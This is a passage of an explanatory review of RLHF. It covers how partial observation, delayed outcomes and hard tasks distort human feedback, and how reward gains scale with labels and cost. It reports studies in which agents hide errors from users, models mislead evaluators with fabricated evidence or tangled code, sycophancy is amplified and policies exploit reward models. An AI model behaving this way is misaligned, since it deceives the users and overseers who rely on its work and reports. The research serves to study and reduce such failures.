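The judge chooses between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry model, but uses G_obs, the value guessed from the observation, instead of the true value. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if they were based on the true value. If each sequence always produces the same observation, then with unlimited labels the reward model learns G_obs, and the policy learns to do whatever looks best to the judge.

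Lang and colleagues name two ways in which this goes wrong, comparing the policy that looks best with the policy that is best. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the best one because the judge overestimates it more. The definition concerns the effect on the judge and requires no intention to deceive. In overjustification, the judge underestimates the policy less than the best one, but the policy gives up some of its true value to achieve this. The researchers compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

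In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics software and can send error messages to a place where the user won't see them. Suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 5, a visible failure −5, a failure with hidden errors −6, and not trying 0. A log that doesn't mention the installation could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. If the judge thinks a hidden failure is only 10% likely given that log, the judge will value it at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

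| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.6 | 2.76 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF would therefore teach the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, the normal installation would look better only if the judge thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

Too much suspicion from the judge leads to overjustification. Suppose another installation always succeeds but leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging. Success is worth 5 without detailed logging and 4 with it, because the user would prefer not to read a long log. If the judge thinks a silent log means success only 20% of the time, the installation looks worth 1 without detailed logging and 4 with it. RLHF therefore trains the agent to turn on detailed logging, although the user would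 be better off without it.

Lang and colleagues consider cases where each sequence of events always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best is not actually the best, and the best policy does not look best. They prove that in every such case, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The errors are systematic, because every judge with the same beliefs makes them in the same direction. A judge who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would not make them, but judges rarely know this, and the policy keeps changing during training.

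A natural response is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge can observe and believes. This sometimes works, but it can leave several reward functions that fit the labels equally well. In the graphics example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the judge thinks the two cases equally likely, the labels depend only on their average value:

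- True values: 5 for a normal success and 5 for a success with errors hidden, an average of 5.
- Alternative values: 1 for a normal success and 9 for a success with errors hidden, also an average of 5.

Both sets of values give the same probability for every possible label, so no number of labels could rule out the alternative. Under the alternative, hiding errors is worth 3.0 on average and installing normally is worth −1.4, so a learner that settled on it would hide errors.

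In the general result, a matrix B represents the judge's beliefs and converts the value of each sequence into the apparent value of each observation. If B maps a function G′ to zero, adding G′ to the true value changes no labels. The labels therefore determine the true value except for a constant, which has no effect, and any such G′ that rewards for individual states could produce. In the logging example, the only such G′ is zero, so the labels and the judge's beliefs together determine the true value up to that constant.

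Lang and colleagues also tested the two examples with a synthetic judge, using two settings for each. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while a version of RLHF that was given the judge's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the labels left the reward ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

Real judges' beliefs are harder to obtain. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. The paper proposes crediting such feedback to the behaviour people believed they saw. It acknowledges that nobody can yet model those beliefs precisely, because nobody has a list of the features people attend to. However, Lang and colleagues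 prove that when the labels leave no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred value. Recording what judges believe happened, as well as which clip they prefer, would provide at least some data for modelling their beliefs.

### Delayed consequences

A clip of behaviour usually ends before its consequences are known, so the judge has to imagine the rest. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure. A has the higher total reward (−1 against −2), but most people would prefer B. Someone who thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right could reasonably choose A.

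If the learner knows that the grid doesn't wrap and assumes that the judge knows it too, regret gives a misleading explanation of that choice. The learner infers that the judge values being on the left for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return,

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T),

where r is the reward the person cares about and V is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow from the last state. The score then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training fits r and V together. In the grid example, V absorbs the false belief about the left edge, and r still gives a high reward only to reaching the treasure. In chess, V can record that capturing a queen usually helps, while r records that the player wants to win.

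r and V can be separated because r counts at every step of a clip and V only at the last. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two conditions. The person's long-run preferences must follow some reward function, and the person must choose between clips by imagining a future after each in which the clip's effect eventually fades. In any pair of r and V that explains all the person's choices, r then matches those long-run preferences. The agent can pursue that r using accurate knowledge of the world.

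The method needs more labels. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, two simulated people wanted the robot in the same corner, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls. The method recovered the same rewards from both, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, after roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips. That is about 300 labels for each of the 50 unknown values in r and V. Larger differences in V made learning much slower, probably because choices then depended mostly on beliefs about the future and carried little information about r.

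Pairs of clips that end in the same state avoid most of this problem. V is the same for both clips and cancels out, so the label depends only on what happened along the way. Marklund and Van Roy found that such pairs sped up learning. They are easy to construct in a simulator but hard to find when comparing, say, two strategies for running a company.

Delay therefore causes a systematic error that the learner can in principle correct, as long as people choose by bootstrapped return. If they judge by regret and have false beliefs about the world, none of the three models recovers the right reward. In a predictable world, regret and bootstrapped return lead to the same choice when both clips start in the same state, so it also helps to pair clips that do. All the evidence for the method comes from simulated people whose choices matched its assumptions exactly.

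A more direct remedy is to show the judge what happened next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares immediate feedback, which depends on a person's foresight, with feedback given after the person sees a simulated outcome. In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can look up eight features of each product, but the customer can't. A customer who needs an 8K television may be delighted to hear that one is available and find out only after the purchase that the chatbot was wrong.

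Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the preference labels. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero, but training on feedback given after the simulated outcome raised both.

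Two hundred people then used the shopping chatbots and rated the service from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

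These results show that immediate ratings can fail to distinguish a misleading adviser from a useful one. They don't measure how misleading the chatbot would have become if it had been trained on labels from real people, because an AI judge supplied the labels. The shopping task also depends on simple facts, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulation.

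The method doesn't require a perfect simulator. The simulation leaves out what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes. It can still learn to give bad advice from errors in the simulator, though. Judging in hindsight also reintroduces luck, because the judge learns no more about a risky choice from one simulated outcome than from one real outcome. Showing the judge several simulated outcomes for each choice would reduce that noise and take little extra human time.

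### Tasks too hard for the judge

Judgements can also be less informative because the judge lacks the time or skill to use the evidence, even when nothing is random, hidden or delayed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could check a model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write tests and run the code.

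The team sampled 250 questions for each task and paid people more for correct decisions. For the reading task, it trained one policy with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, it had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team gave each program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

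| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while their correctness barely changed. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the rise in approval. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

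A rebuttal has since weakened the broader conclusion that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in a 2026 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that training had cut the reading passages to 482 tokens, which left too little information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right, and the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly.

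Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, used a newer policy with room for it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passage again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, and the fall in accuracy may have depended on other details of the original setup.

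They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because a person short of time can't check a long passage either. This is true of some real tasks, but the original paper didn't mention these limits and presented its training as standard practice.

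The increase in evaluators' error rates was still measured in real people, and it shows how persuasive a policy can become when its training doesn't reward correct answers. It is poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. Difficulty alone may only make people guess, which adds noise to their judgements. Their errors become systematic when the policy learns which wrong answers they accept.

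### When more labels help and when they entrench a mistake

More labels bring a reward model closer to the average judgement of the people who supply them. That helps if the average judgement favours the better option, even by as little as the 55% in the two-plan example. If it favours the worse option, each extra label does harm. The rates at which Wen and colleagues' readers accepted wrong answers from the task-specific policy fall on both sides of 50%. If judges voted independently and every wrong answer were equally convincing, a majority vote would accept a wrong answer this often:

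| Number of judges | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 65% |
| 3 | 37% | 72% |
| 25 | 18% | 94% |

Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so actual votes would change less sharply. The direction of the change would still depend on whether each answer fooled most judges.

Policy training can also turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, when agreeable answers are over-represented among the starting policy's high-scoring answers. In the simplest case, where the reward depends only on whether the answer agrees, training to the optimum under the usual KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing and β is the strength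 of the penalty.

Suppose labellers prefer the agreeable answer 53% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.12, as in the earlier example of rater bias. With Stiennon and colleagues' penalty of 0.05, the odds that the policy agrees rise by a factor of exp(2.4), or about 11. A policy that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time would end up agreeing with them 73% of the time. Collecting more labels would only make this drift more certain. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which addresses the bias directly, but someone must first identify it.

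Making judgements better informed can correct errors that collecting more of them can't. In Liang and colleagues' study, immediate ratings favoured the chatbot trained on immediate feedback by 0.05 points, although it was the worse adviser. If that gap is real, about 3,200 ratings of each chatbot would be enough to put it two standard errors above zero, which would lead to choosing the worse adviser. After people learned the outcome, their ratings favoured the better adviser by 1.06 points, and 13 ratings of each chatbot would have been enough to reach the same threshold.

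## How quickly do the gains shrink as labels accumulate?

More labels usually make a reward model more accurate, but a more accurate reward model doesn't improve the policy by the same amount. Researchers have therefore measured both how well the reward model predicts people's choices and how good a policy becomes when it trains against it. Both improve more slowly as labels accumulate, and overoptimising against the reward model can make the policy worse.

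### Predicting people's choices

A reward model's accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Bai and colleagues trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and fitted a rough formula to their accuracy on helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the usual meaning of a plain "log" in this field, ten times as many comparisons add 0.015 × 2.303, or about 3.5 percentage points. If the base is 10, they add 1.5 points.

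With either base, going from 8,000 comparisons to 80,000 adds as much accuracy as going from 80,000 to 800,000. The first step takes 72,000 extra labels and the second takes 720,000, so the average label in the second step adds a tenth as much.

The curve must also level off eventually. If 25% of labels are wrong, as the crowdworkers' agreement with researchers implies, even a perfect model would match only 75% of them. With the natural logarithm, the formula reaches 75% at about 590,000 comparisons. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the reward models did several points worse on the sample used to measure agreement than on the full test set.

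Labels also become harder to learn from as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. They suggest this may be because good answers are harder to tell apart, are rarer in the training data, and tend to have similar scores. Not every dataset follows a simple curve, either. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, results changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion.

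### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

Measuring how the policy responds takes far more labels, because someone has to judge its true quality at many points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

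They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true score, R, followed

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

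α describes how much true quality rises as the policy starts to move, and β describes how much the reward model's errors reduce that gain as the policy moves further. (This β is separate from the penalty strength and the noise scale.) In both formulas the gain rises and then falls. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), so a reward model with the same α and half the β allows twice the peak gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000.

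Random error in the reward model explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing high scores then selects for both quality and noise. If the two vary equally, half of any rise in score is, on average, a rise in true quality. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model continues to favour length well past the point where it helps.

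More comparisons raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't help. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, so their law doesn't predict how much another 10,000 labels would help.

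Bai and colleagues saw overoptimisation with human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 samples of policy training. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on preference labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policies' win rates followed the same formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

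### More computing with the same reward model

A developer with few labels might try to get more from the existing reward model by training longer or using larger models. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training more than 20 models on a mixture of chat, mathematics and programming, with policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters.

A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning before RLHF. The table shows its average after training with PPO.

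| Reward model | 4 responses sampled per prompt | 16 responses sampled per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5% | 53.6% |

The larger reward model helped on reasoning, but the smaller one did better on a test of general chat quality. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted the noise in people's preferences. They had more than 200,000 prompts for policy training, but most of the improvement came early. The reward kept rising after the test results levelled off.

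Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% for the smallest policy and 1.9% for the largest. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model, although it didn't start to overoptimise any sooner.

These experiments varied computing power and prompts, not human labels. Hou and colleagues varied the reward model's training data in only one test, which used solutions, each marked right or wrong, to 11,000 mathematics questions. For the same total number of solutions, using more questions worked better than using more solutions per question. How fast returns diminish therefore depends partly on whether the new data include new questions.

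### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived the dependence on labels that Gao and colleagues couldn't find. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, meaning that the policy's KL divergence may not exceed K, the largest possible gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The gains depend on the number of labels and on how far the policy can move. Whichever is smaller sets the limit, and increasing the other doesn't help.

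Their theoretical model treats training as a choice from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response relevant with probability p. The labels cover M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or which responses the prompt will make relevant. The starting policy ignores reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy sees the labels and picks a relevant response, and its gain is how far its average reward exceeds μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

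gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two halves, one for each limit.

**The KL limit.** Excellent responses are rare under the starting policy, and a policy that stays close to it can't choose them much more often. A standard inequality makes this precise. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. With Gaussian rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

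t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and therefore gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so we can choose the t that minimizes the right-hand side, t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The number of labels also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns only μ on average. Any gain must come from the compared responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. Even if the labels revealed the exact reward of each one, the policy could do no better than pick the best. The best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N) on average, and a calculation like the one above gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

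The logarithm appears because a bell curve has so few extreme values. A response at least three standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 740 draws, and one at least four above about once in 31,600. Going from three to four therefore takes over 40 times as many draws, and the next step takes even more.

Better judges can't raise the limit, because the second half already assumes perfect knowledge of every compared response. Aouad and colleagues also give a method that earns at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of this upper limit when M is large. It ranks a set of responses by comparing every pair once. With 10,000 comparisons, the set can hold 141 responses, which takes 9,870 labels. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant response, or the best of a random few if its KL budget is small. If the labels are noisy, responses can be ranked approximately by the share of comparisons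 they win, and the loss from ranking errors shrinks to zero as M grows.

### Setting the KL budget and counting the gain

The law also suggests how far to let the policy move. Picking the best of s responses from the starting policy gives a KL divergence of at most log s. Labels that cover about pM relevant responses can guide a choice among roughly that many, so a reasonable KL budget K is about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the labels, while a larger one lets the policy move beyond what they can guide, where it is more likely to exploit errors in the reward model. With ten times as many labels, K can therefore rise by log 10, or about 2.3, whatever the value of p.

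The next table sets the constants aside and assumes that K grows enough not to be the limit.

| Comparisons | √log M | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 4.01 | 8% |

The percentages apply to the gain over the starting policy. Each row uses ten times as many labels as the one above but adds slightly less gain, so each new label adds, on average, less than a tenth as much. Doubling the gain from 10,000 comparisons would require quadrupling log M, which takes 10¹⁶ comparisons.

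The constants can change these figures considerably. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the upper limit rises by 20% between 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons and by another 14% between 100,000 and a million. Each tenfold increase in comparisons has a proportionally larger effect here because the gain is smaller to begin with.

### Testing the law with a model as judge

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a judge, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and labelled 300 pairs of responses for each. Training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to 300,000, covering all 1,000. The number of comparisons per prompt stayed the same, so larger training sets also covered more prompts.

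They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each trained reward model, they found the n at which best-of-n sampling earned the highest score from the judge. They also tried exponential tilting, which gives high-scoring responses more weight and approximates what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. They fitted four curves to the best gains from ten training-set sizes.

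In one condition, the judge always chose the response it scored higher. In a noisy condition, it sampled its choice from Bradley-Terry probabilities. This changed 33.6% of the labels, a higher error rate than the 25% estimated for Bai and colleagues' data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in gains that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Reward model and labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
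|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, the √log M curve had an R² between 0.970 and 0.992 with exact labels and between 0.947 and 0.963 with noisy ones. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. With the smallest reward model, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two, and log M fitted the noisy labels slightly better. With exact labels and the two larger reward models, the test favoured √log M.

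If the gain grew as log M, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise it by 25% instead of 12%, and the next tenfold increase would raise it by 20% instead of 10%. Even then, the average label added in each tenfold increase would contribute only a tenth as much as in the previous one.

The experiments also measured the best available gain rather than the gain a developer would get. Aouad and colleagues found the best n by checking the judge's scores, which would take more labels if the judges were human. They report no equivalent fit for how the best KL budget changes with the number of comparisons, so the advice to raise K with log M rests mainly on the theory.

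### What the law assumes

The theory assumes that a reward model learns nothing from labels about responses outside the comparisons. Real reward models generalise, and in the experiments every test response belonged to a prompt that the reward model had never seen. The parameter p represents this generalisation only crudely, and nobody has measured it. Best-of-8,192 sampling allows a KL divergence of about 8, so if p were 1, the KL limit would have started to restrict the gains after about 1,500 comparisons. The gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, so either p is below about 0.5% or the policies stayed well short of the theoretical limit. The experiments therefore support the shape of the curve more strongly than the theory's explanation for it.

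The bell curve is also an assumption. On four test prompts, the judge's scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. If some task had a longer tail of exceptionally good responses, searching for them would keep producing gains for longer. If the tail fell off exponentially, for example, the best score in N draws would grow as log N instead of √log N.

The law covers pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't limit online collection, where earlier labels help choose later pairs.

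The judge had no systematic error relative to the target, which probably matters most in practice. The same 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels and measured the gain, so anything it preferred counted as an improvement. Its noisy labels contained only random mistakes. If people's labels contain systematic errors, the law describes progress towards what people reward, which may not benefit them. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the things still to test.

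### Where more data still helps

The largest experiment on dataset size suggests that returns depend on what the reward model has to recognise. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, as free preference labels. They formed about 15 million pairs of answers with different vote totals and trained reward models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They tracked the logistic loss on three kinds of test:

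- **Adversarial tests** contain well-written answers with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or an irrelevant reply. Loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
- **Objective tests** have known right answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The largest model improved on all of them as data increased, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
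- **Subjective tests** measure agreement with the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, whatever the size of the model.

The steady falls in loss followed a power law, with each doubling of the data cutting the loss by about the same proportion. Returns still diminish, because each doubling requires as many new pairs as were already used. But the pattern shows that a reward model can keep learning from millions of labels when better and worse answers differ in ways the model can verify.

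Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Early in training, their reward model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82% of forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the others stayed about the same. The reward model thus became less dependent on length, which hurt its results on tests whose judges liked long, heavily formatted answers. After correcting for style, the largest model scored higher than the medium-sized one on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't improve results. Wang and colleagues don't settle on a reason, but they suspect that forum votes conflict with the judges' tastes in other ways.

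The forum votes also reduced the need for other labels. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three preference datasets, with and without prior training on the votes. The table shows how accurately the models picked correct answers to mathematics problems.

| Preference dataset | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | 69.9% | 77.2% |
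| 100,000 comparisons | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| 800,000 comparisons | 79.4% | 83.0% |

Training on 7,000 comparisons with the votes came within about two points of training on 800,000 without them. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels. On Chatbot Arena preferences, the votes added less than two points in each case.

Adding preference pairs without checking their labels can bring no benefit. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 16 million pairs from public datasets for an early version of their reward model. Training on an extra 12 million of these pairs, unchecked, did not improve on their starting model. When people and AI models checked the labels first, results kept improving as the dataset grew, and the largest improvement came from the largest addition. A model with 8 billion parameters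 outperformed the best earlier public model, which had 70 billion, after training on about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million.

This is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' law, because their judge applied a single standard throughout. Public datasets combine many standards and contain many wrong labels, so a larger dataset doesn't necessarily contain more information about any particular standard.

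Prompts for policy training show a similar pattern, though they are not preference labels. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's responses above reference answers that were supposed to be hard to beat. The researchers read these responses and found that many were worse than the references and had exploited flaws in the reward model.

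Shen and colleagues improved the policy by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. Keeping 20% or 50% produced worse results. How long training continued to help depended on the source of the reward. Test results improved throughout training on tasks with automatic checks, such as running a program. They improved for about 2,800 steps with a reward model that compared responses with known correct answers, and began to fall after about 2,100 steps with a reward model fitted to preferences alone.

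## What does it cost to collect human feedback at scale?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues paid $36 for the 5,500 human comparisons used in an Atari run, or about 0.65 cents each. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price at $1 or more per comparison, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. People could judge video game clips in a few seconds without expertise, but judging a contract or a program takes minutes and professional training. The buyer also pays for checking, written instructions and unused labels.

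### From an hourly rate to a price per label

These costs combine roughly as follows:

cost per usable pair = (hourly price × hours per judgement × judgements per pair) / share of pairs kept + fixed costs / number of usable pairs.

The fixed costs include writing the instructions and building the software that shows answers to judges and passes their choices on to training.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ordinary crowdwork costs $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison. The estimate covers only labour, dividing the minimum of $60,000 that a 2022 project paid crowdworkers by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) quotes a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1 for annotating one example. It also reports that fine-tuning a small language model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour, or about 0.02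 cents per example. Labels now account for nearly all of the cost of simple fine-tuning, though reinforcement learning needs much more computing.

Expert prices come mostly from job advertisements, which show what companies offer rather than what they end up paying. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates that Bloomberg collected in October 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of companies that recruit judges, and the figures used here are from 4 December 2026. Staton's profile in the Financial Times gives average pay at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI models. The third column below gives the price of a ten-minute judgement at each rate, since Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes for checking one program.

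| Judge | Hourly rate | Ten minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | $67 | PYMNTS |
| Radiologist | Up to $375 | $63 | Staton |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $28 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | $20 | PYMNTS |
| Average Mercor contractor | $95 | $16 | Staton |
| Mathematics and science, median for US roles | $90 | $15 | AITraining.jobs |

Pay for similar work varies widely between platforms. In a typical category open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the platforms' median rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour.

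Customers pay more for human feedback than the people who provide it receive. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to a financial document reported by The Information in July 2026 and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that ratio, an expert who earns $95 an hour costs the customer about $142, and a ten-minute judgement costs about $24.

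Quality control multiplies the price. With three judgements per pair, the minimum in HelpSteer3-Preference, the $24 comparison costs $71. If the buyer then drops a fifth of the pairs because the judges disagree, each usable pair costs $89, before fixed costs.

Buying a small amount of feedback may also make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, priced at $1.30 each. Before this training, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 comparisons ($300), its win rate fell to 20%, perhaps because so little data damaged a skill the model already had. The win rate recovered to 42% after about 6,000 comparisons ($7,800) and reached 52% after 10,000 ($13,000). Spending a further $2,600 added one percentage point.

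### A $500,000 purchase

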